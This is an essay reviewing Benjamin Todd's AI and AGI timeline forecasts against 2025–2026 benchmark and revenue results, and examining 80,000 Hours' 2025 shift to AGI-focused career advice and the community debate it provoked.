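Automating AI research is a narrower achievement, so someone could expect it in 2028 and still accept the panel's date. But the panel has been too cautious about mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI solved one in September 2026, four months after the panel gave its 2050 date.

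A forecast with a clear definition is more useful than one without, even if its date is distant. Lee notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so nobody will know for certain whether the prediction came true.

### Scoring Todd's predictions

Todd (2026) graded his own forecasts that October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Some came from the March 2025 essay, where he had extended the trend on each benchmark. Others were formal forecasts for LEAP, which he joined that August. He says he filled those in rather hurriedly.

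| Prediction | Record by autumn 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The four drivers of progress keep working through 2028 | All still working, though pretraining has grown more slowly | Right so far |
| 6-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 (March essay) | Over 16 hours at 50% success in September | Too slow |
| 6-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 (LEAP) | About 3 hours in September | Undecided |
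| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 (LEAP) | 94% in September | Far too slow |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 | Far too slow |
| AI assists with 12% of work tasks by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Undecided |
| Frontier AI revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | About $100 billion | Probably too high |
| 7% chance that AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027 | Solved in September 2026 | Far too low |
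| Most of the economy carries on as normal for a while | No large effect on GDP or employment | Right |

Todd twice predicted a six-hour time horizon, at different success rates. In his March table, he used METR's usual measure, the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% success, and predicted that it would rise from 30 minutes at the end of 2024 to six hours at the end of 2026, doubling about every 6.7 months. It reached 16 hours by September 2026, which took a doubling about every four months. Todd recalls that his forecasts were often halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one, but the March forecast followed the slower trend almost exactly.

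He considers the LEAP forecast, at 80% success, to be on track, which is optimistic. By his account, models had reached three hours in April, and 80,000 Hours still gave that figure in September. If the horizon doubles every four months from September, it will be a little over five hours at the end of December, just inside his range of five to nine.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was much further off. He blames this on doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and on not appreciating that going from 2% to 4% on a test takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

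Other forecasters did much better on the same test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey from around the time of o3 in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual result of 40.7%. Todd gave a lower number months later, though he was forecasting a year further ahead. The survey's forecasts were also nearly exact for RE-Bench. They were too low for computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity (62%, 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%, 80.9%). So the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI does not hold for 2025.

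Todd's title fits 2026 better. In *Hurtling through 2026*, published on Planned Obsolescence, another forecaster found that a January prediction of the time horizon already looked too cautious by early March. AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems.

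He counted three of his LEAP forecasts as within his intervals and two as much too slow. But he did this in October, and his forecasts of revenue and the 80% time horizon were for the end of December, so it was too early to judge them. If revenue grows from about $100 billion at the 5.5x a year that 80,000 Hours reports, it will end the year at around $150 billion, well below his median forecast of $225 billion.

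The review is good evidence that Todd's errors ran mostly in one direction. He had published the March numbers in advance, other organisations measured the results, and he reported his bad misses. But he chose which predictions to grade, and the March figures had no probabilities attached, so nobody can work out how well calibrated he was. Several misses in the same direction may also amount to one mistake, because the benchmarks tend to rise together when better reinforcement learning improves both maths and coding.

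Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they described. They revised that estimate to about 75% in July. Progress was therefore slower than their scenario but faster than Todd's extrapolations.

These scores can't settle when AGI will arrive, because benchmarks mostly measure easily checked work, where AI is strongest. Results on messier work were poor when Wiblin reviewed them for 80,000 Hours in July. On AA-Briefcase, which gives models a month's worth of office work, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. The bank balance of a San Francisco shop managed by Claude had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

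Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than test scores, since customers pay for what they find useful, and it has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

### Todd's estimates in October 2026

Absent a major pause in AI development, Todd gives roughly 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one and 30% to everything else. The fast scenario could bring transformative AI as early as 2027. In the medium one, transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but AI that can automate coding still arrives in the early 2030s. AGI might follow one year later, or three to ten years later. The remaining 30% includes a long scenario in which AI becomes excellent at well-defined tasks but never manages the open-ended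 work needed for a new era of growth, and the world looks fairly normal for decades.

The 40% is Todd's probability for the fast scenario, not for AGI by 2030. He defines that scenario by what AI could do to the world, whereas his current definition of AGI requires AI to beat humans at almost all cognitive tasks. An AI system could be good enough at AI research to transform the field while still being bad at many other jobs. As an example of the fast view, he cites the AI Futures Project, which expects an automated coder in about 2027–2030 and AI that outperforms experts at almost everything one to three years later. On those dates, AGI could arrive as late as 2033.

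The 40% is also conditional on no pause. Someone who saw a one-in-five chance of a pause long enough to rule out the fast scenario would have to lower it to 32%.

Todd gives less precise odds for AGI itself. He thinks it is overconfident to put the chance before 2030 below 10%, describes his own figure as "significantly higher", and puts the chance by 2035 above 50%. The fast and medium scenarios total 70%, which allows for the possibility that AI is transformative by the mid-2030s but still falls short of AGI.

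In 2025 Todd had put the chance of transformative AI by around 2030 at roughly 50:50. He did not raise that number after finding that he had underestimated 18 months of progress. The old and new estimates cover slightly different periods, and they differ by less than the 25 points by which he says the new ones could vary.

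## The change in career advice and the response to it

Todd's career advice holds even if AGI by 2030 is unlikely, as long as the chance is high enough that a reader would do more good by moving into AI than by staying put. In his March 2025 primer on the 80,000 Hours site, Todd estimated that only a few thousand people worked full time on AI risks, compared with the millions who work on problems such as international development and climate change. One more person should make more difference in the smaller field. He added that AGI could soon make many other ways of doing good obsolete, which made the work urgent.

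He also wrote that it was "extremely hard to know" whether work on AI risk helped or did harm, and that anyone who felt confident about it probably wasn't thinking carefully enough. People who worry about AI disagree even about whether to work at the leading AI companies. Some would avoid them altogether, while others want worried people at even the most reckless ones.

### Who should move, and how soon

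Todd titled his April essay "Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?" He had already answered this question in the primer, where his advice depended on how much experience the reader had.

Todd advised people over about 25 with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and talking to people in the field, and then to apply for jobs. There were hundreds of openings, most of them not technical. If their applications failed, he advised them to ask people in the field how to spend the next 3 to 12 months becoming better candidates. People just starting out could try applying too, but he thought they would more often need one to three years to learn a useful skill first, such as machine-learning engineering, information security or how to work in government.

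Readers who couldn't change jobs could give money, help other people think clearly about AI, or get ready to switch later. Todd told everyone to have a backup plan in case AGI came late or never.

Todd didn't want people to drop everything. Even if AGI arrived in 3 to 5 years, he expected unusually good opportunities to continue for 1 to 10 years afterwards, so readers had 4 to 15 years to plan for. He thought spending a year on becoming 30% more productive was probably worthwhile.

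Whether a year of training is worthwhile depends on the length of the period. Someone who trains for the first of T years, and contributes nothing that year, does 1.3 × (T − 1) years' worth of work in total, which is more than T only if the period is longer than about 4.3 years. At the short end of Todd's range, training slightly reduces the total (3.9 years of work instead of 4), and at the long end it increases it by about a fifth (18.2 instead of 15). This calculation treats every year as equally important, but Todd thought the most pivotal moments would come when companies first deployed systems powerful enough to lock in a particular future. If he is right, training is worth more than the calculation implies, as long as it ends before then.

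He suggested that anyone still undecided try working on AI for five years. He argued that even if AGI didn't arrive, AI would still be a big deal, and people could probably return to their old careers. Returning is easier for a programmer than for a surgeon or an academic, and the primer contains no evidence about how people fare when they go back.

### Advice for people worried about their own jobs

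In 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, his June 2025 essay on staying employable, Todd argued that automation lowers the value of the skills a machine takes over but often raises the value of those it doesn't. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in a bank branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and the total number of tellers kept rising until 2008. Then online banking replaced much more of the job, and the number fell. (Todd says the rise lasted two decades, but by his own dates it was nearer 15 years.)

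Todd expected a skill to gain value if it was hard for AI, if companies needed it to deploy AI, if it produced something people would buy far more of, or if few others could learn it. His examples included managing people, getting things done in government and complex physical work. His main recommendation was to learn to solve real problems with AI, which most readers could do in their existing jobs.

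Many of these skills also appear in the primer. However, the primer recommends machine-learning engineering for safety research, while in June Todd listed coding and applied maths among the skills with an uncertain future. A reader could also follow all of the June advice and succeed at an AI startup without reducing any risk from AI.

The advice in the June essay depends very little on when AGI arrives. Todd cited an Epoch AI model in which wages rise about tenfold and then crash in the late 2030s, once AI can do every task. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising indefinitely. He gave the same advice for both cases because partial automation comes first in each.

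### The announcement of March 2025

80,000 Hours announced on 20 March 2025 that it would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It planned to spend the year learning how to make such a transition more likely, explaining how people could help, connecting them with jobs, and building a faster-moving culture.

Todd made the public case for short timelines, but there is no good evidence that he made this decision, and the announcement doesn't name him. Niel Bowerman had been chief executive of 80,000 Hours since January 2024, according to the organisation's summary of its review of 2023 to mid-2025. He took over after a long interim period that followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

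80,000 Hours said it would keep its articles and podcasts on other causes online but might promote them less. It would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI and less to build the effective altruism community. The job board would still include other jobs, but with a higher bar for listing them. Staff would judge new work by how much it helped AI go well, so an article on engineered pandemics could still qualify. The organisation acknowledged that it was leaving other causes more neglected. It referred readers to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, two other career-advice organisations, and encouraged people to start new ones for fields such as nuclear security.

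The change was smaller for 80,000 Hours' advisers than for its podcast and articles. The organisation had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk. The podcast had covered a wide range of subjects, and writing articles on other causes had left staff less time for AI.

The organisation set a "reasonably high threshold" for reconsidering its strategy but named no specific event that would meet it. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong and to revisit its goals after 2025.

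In the Effective Altruism Forum version of its announcement, 80,000 Hours called AGI "by 2030" plausible. The website version, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, now reads "within the next decade", but according to a footnote it also read "by 2030" through January 2026. 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period a probability above 50%.

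The organisation moved its forecast later but kept its strategy. That is reasonable if the strategy requires only a substantial chance of AGI within about ten years, but it means the date in the original announcement mattered less than readers might have thought.

### The response on the Effective Altruism Forum

A commenter called Rocky found the new direction valuable and even exciting, but was "deeply saddened" to lose what it would replace. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AGI work under a separate name and keep at least a small version of the old service, because newer projects couldn't quickly replace a site with thirteen years of refinement, a high search ranking and people's trust. Rocky also argued that short timelines made some other work more urgent. If transformative AI was five years away, the world needed nuclear risk experts to do their best work immediately, whether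 or not they believed the forecast.

A staff member replied that the organisation had considered a separate site and might still create one, but that it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, and the website didn't convey how urgent staff thought AI was. The staff member agreed that nuclear and biological risks still mattered and said the organisation had recently updated its material on both. They also conceded that 80,000 Hours might reach fewer of its traditional readers, which "might even reduce our impact on AI".

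This is a stronger argument about how to spend the next hour of staff time than it is a response to Rocky's main worry. Old articles can remain useful for years, but a newcomer to a site about AGI may never look for them. One young reader described finding the organisation's list of world problems, receiving its career coaching, and then giving up plans for clinical medicine to work on biosecurity. The reader doubted that the same would happen to someone who arrived after the change.

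That reader complained mainly about the lack of warning. 80,000 Hours had not consulted the community or announced its plans in advance, as far as the reader knew, and notice would have given groups such as Probably Good time to prepare. University groups also used 80,000 Hours articles in their introductory courses and needed to know whether the links would keep working.

Others were less troubled. One commenter said the most influential people in effective altruism had favoured AI for years and the announcement made this official. The commenter preferred the new openness because it let young people make better-informed choices. The young reader was partly persuaded. Another commenter disagreed with the new strategy but doubted that a few months' notice would have changed much, and thought an independent organisation should do what it believed was best. The organisation said in its defence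 that publishing the strategy had let other groups assess it and adjust their plans. But they could do this only after the decision, so the defence doesn't really answer the complaint.

One commenter made the most practical suggestion, which was that 80,000 Hours publicly commit to returning to a broader focus if the forecast failed. The commenter proposed naming a level of AI investment, or a benchmark that models would have to reach by 2030. The organisation could have done this with little difficulty. In the website version, which it revised in 2026, 80,000 Hours still says it is planning to identify signs of failure but doesn't list any. A benchmark threshold would probably not have triggered a reversal so far, since models have beaten most of Todd's predictions, but people who work on other causes would have known what to expect.

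Readers also worried that effective altruism would stop growing. The head of 80,000 Hours' web programme guessed that the organisation would contribute at least slightly less to that growth, and had personally abandoned an update to its article on building effective altruism. The programme head explained that growth had always been a side effect of the career advice rather than a target. A later critic thought 80,000 Hours had stopped asking how to do the most good, and the programme head replied that it was now asking that question within AI. Bowerman had spent several weeks comparing problems such as AI-assisted coups, the welfare of digital minds and misaligned systems.

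80,000 Hours had a lot of influence to lose. Its full review (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports that in a 2024 survey of effective altruists, the organisation was still a major reason people had joined the movement. Its headcount grew by 53% from 2022 to 2024, and the time people spent on its material grew by 30%. These figures predate the announcement, so they can't show whether the new strategy has worked. The organisation kept expanding afterwards and had 50 staff by the time of its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025.

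### The book and interview of 2026

Todd's book, *80,000 Hours*, came out in the United States on 26 May 2026, according to *Your Biggest Lever*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with him. It is a new edition of the organisation's general career guide, with two added chapters on AI, one about jobs and one about why AI is the most pressing issue. The rest still focuses on finding a fulfilling career that does good. Todd says his views on which causes matter most are "a relatively small part of the material".

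In an interview for 80,000 Hours recorded that May, he described short, medium and long scenarios for AI and told most people not to plan as if it were "three years or nothing". Qureshi (2026), who hosted the interview, summarised this as a reason not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline.

Some people argue that everyone should plan for the short scenario, because it is the most dangerous and the world would be least prepared for it. Todd replied that a student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029, but might help 10 or 100 times as much after ten years in government. He therefore advised younger people to aim for the medium scenario and said that established people, who have less to gain from more preparation, could focus on the short one.

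He explained this with two curves. A person's ability to help rises over time, while the value of each bit of help falls as more people start working on AI, and he said the best year is where the curves cross. The crossing point depends on the units, so this isn't quite right. Impact is ability multiplied by the value of help, so it peaks when ability is growing just fast enough to offset the fall in value. Becoming 10 times as able over ten years means improving by about 26% a year. A student who can do that should aim for a later date unless the value of help is falling by more than about 21% a year. Todd's multiples were rough guesses, but his advice to young people still holds after this correction.

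His advice on how to move had become more specific. He told readers to take a short course on AI risk, choose a broad kind of work, ask people at likely employers how to become a strong candidate within three months, and apply widely for jobs and fellowships. He said a small project would help them stand out, but warned that many of the jobs were very competitive. Organisations reported shortages of people in operations and communications, and there was still a large need for people in government.

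For people who stayed where they were, he put more emphasis on donating and politics. He had noticed that many people who consider AI the most pressing cause still donate to malaria charities, which he thought rarely made sense. METR had told him it had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. He also wanted people to build political support for a pause of a year or two if AI began to accelerate its own development, since he doubted that companies would stop by themselves.

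He sounded more worried about employment than he had the previous June, and thought something like 10% unemployment "could be quite likely" because AI was improving so fast. He still wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because the gap in pay was large and might take years to close.

### If AGI comes later

The advice depends on how likely AGI is to come soon, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that working on AI does k times as much good as a reader's present job if AGI comes soon, and no good otherwise. Switching does more good if the probability of early AGI multiplied by k is greater than 1. So k has to be more than 2 if the probability is 50%, and more than 10 if it is 10%, the lowest figure that Todd doesn't consider overconfident. The real threshold is lower, because work on AI risk would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2040.

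Todd's warning about doing harm can matter as much as his AGI timeline. If a reader's work on AI has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal damage, its expected value is only a fifth of the value of work that is sure to help. Cutting the probability of early AGI from 50% to 10% has the same effect. Someone deciding whether to move into AI work should therefore spend at least as much time on whether a particular job would help as on whether AGI will come by 2030.

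The date matters more for deciding how quickly to act. A reader who expects AGI in 2029 may reasonably skip a long degree that would have benefited them by 2040. In the primer for 80,000 Hours, Todd also wrote that projects which advanced AI could do better in 5–10 years should probably wait. If AGI arrives in 2045, a charity that took this advice will have postponed useful work for a long time, and the people it could have helped will have gone without that help.

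Todd's five-year trial roughly limits how much an individual could lose. 80,000 Hours would find it harder to go back, because after five years of little research on other causes, much of its advice on them would be out of date. It would also have to win back readers who had got used to looking elsewhere.
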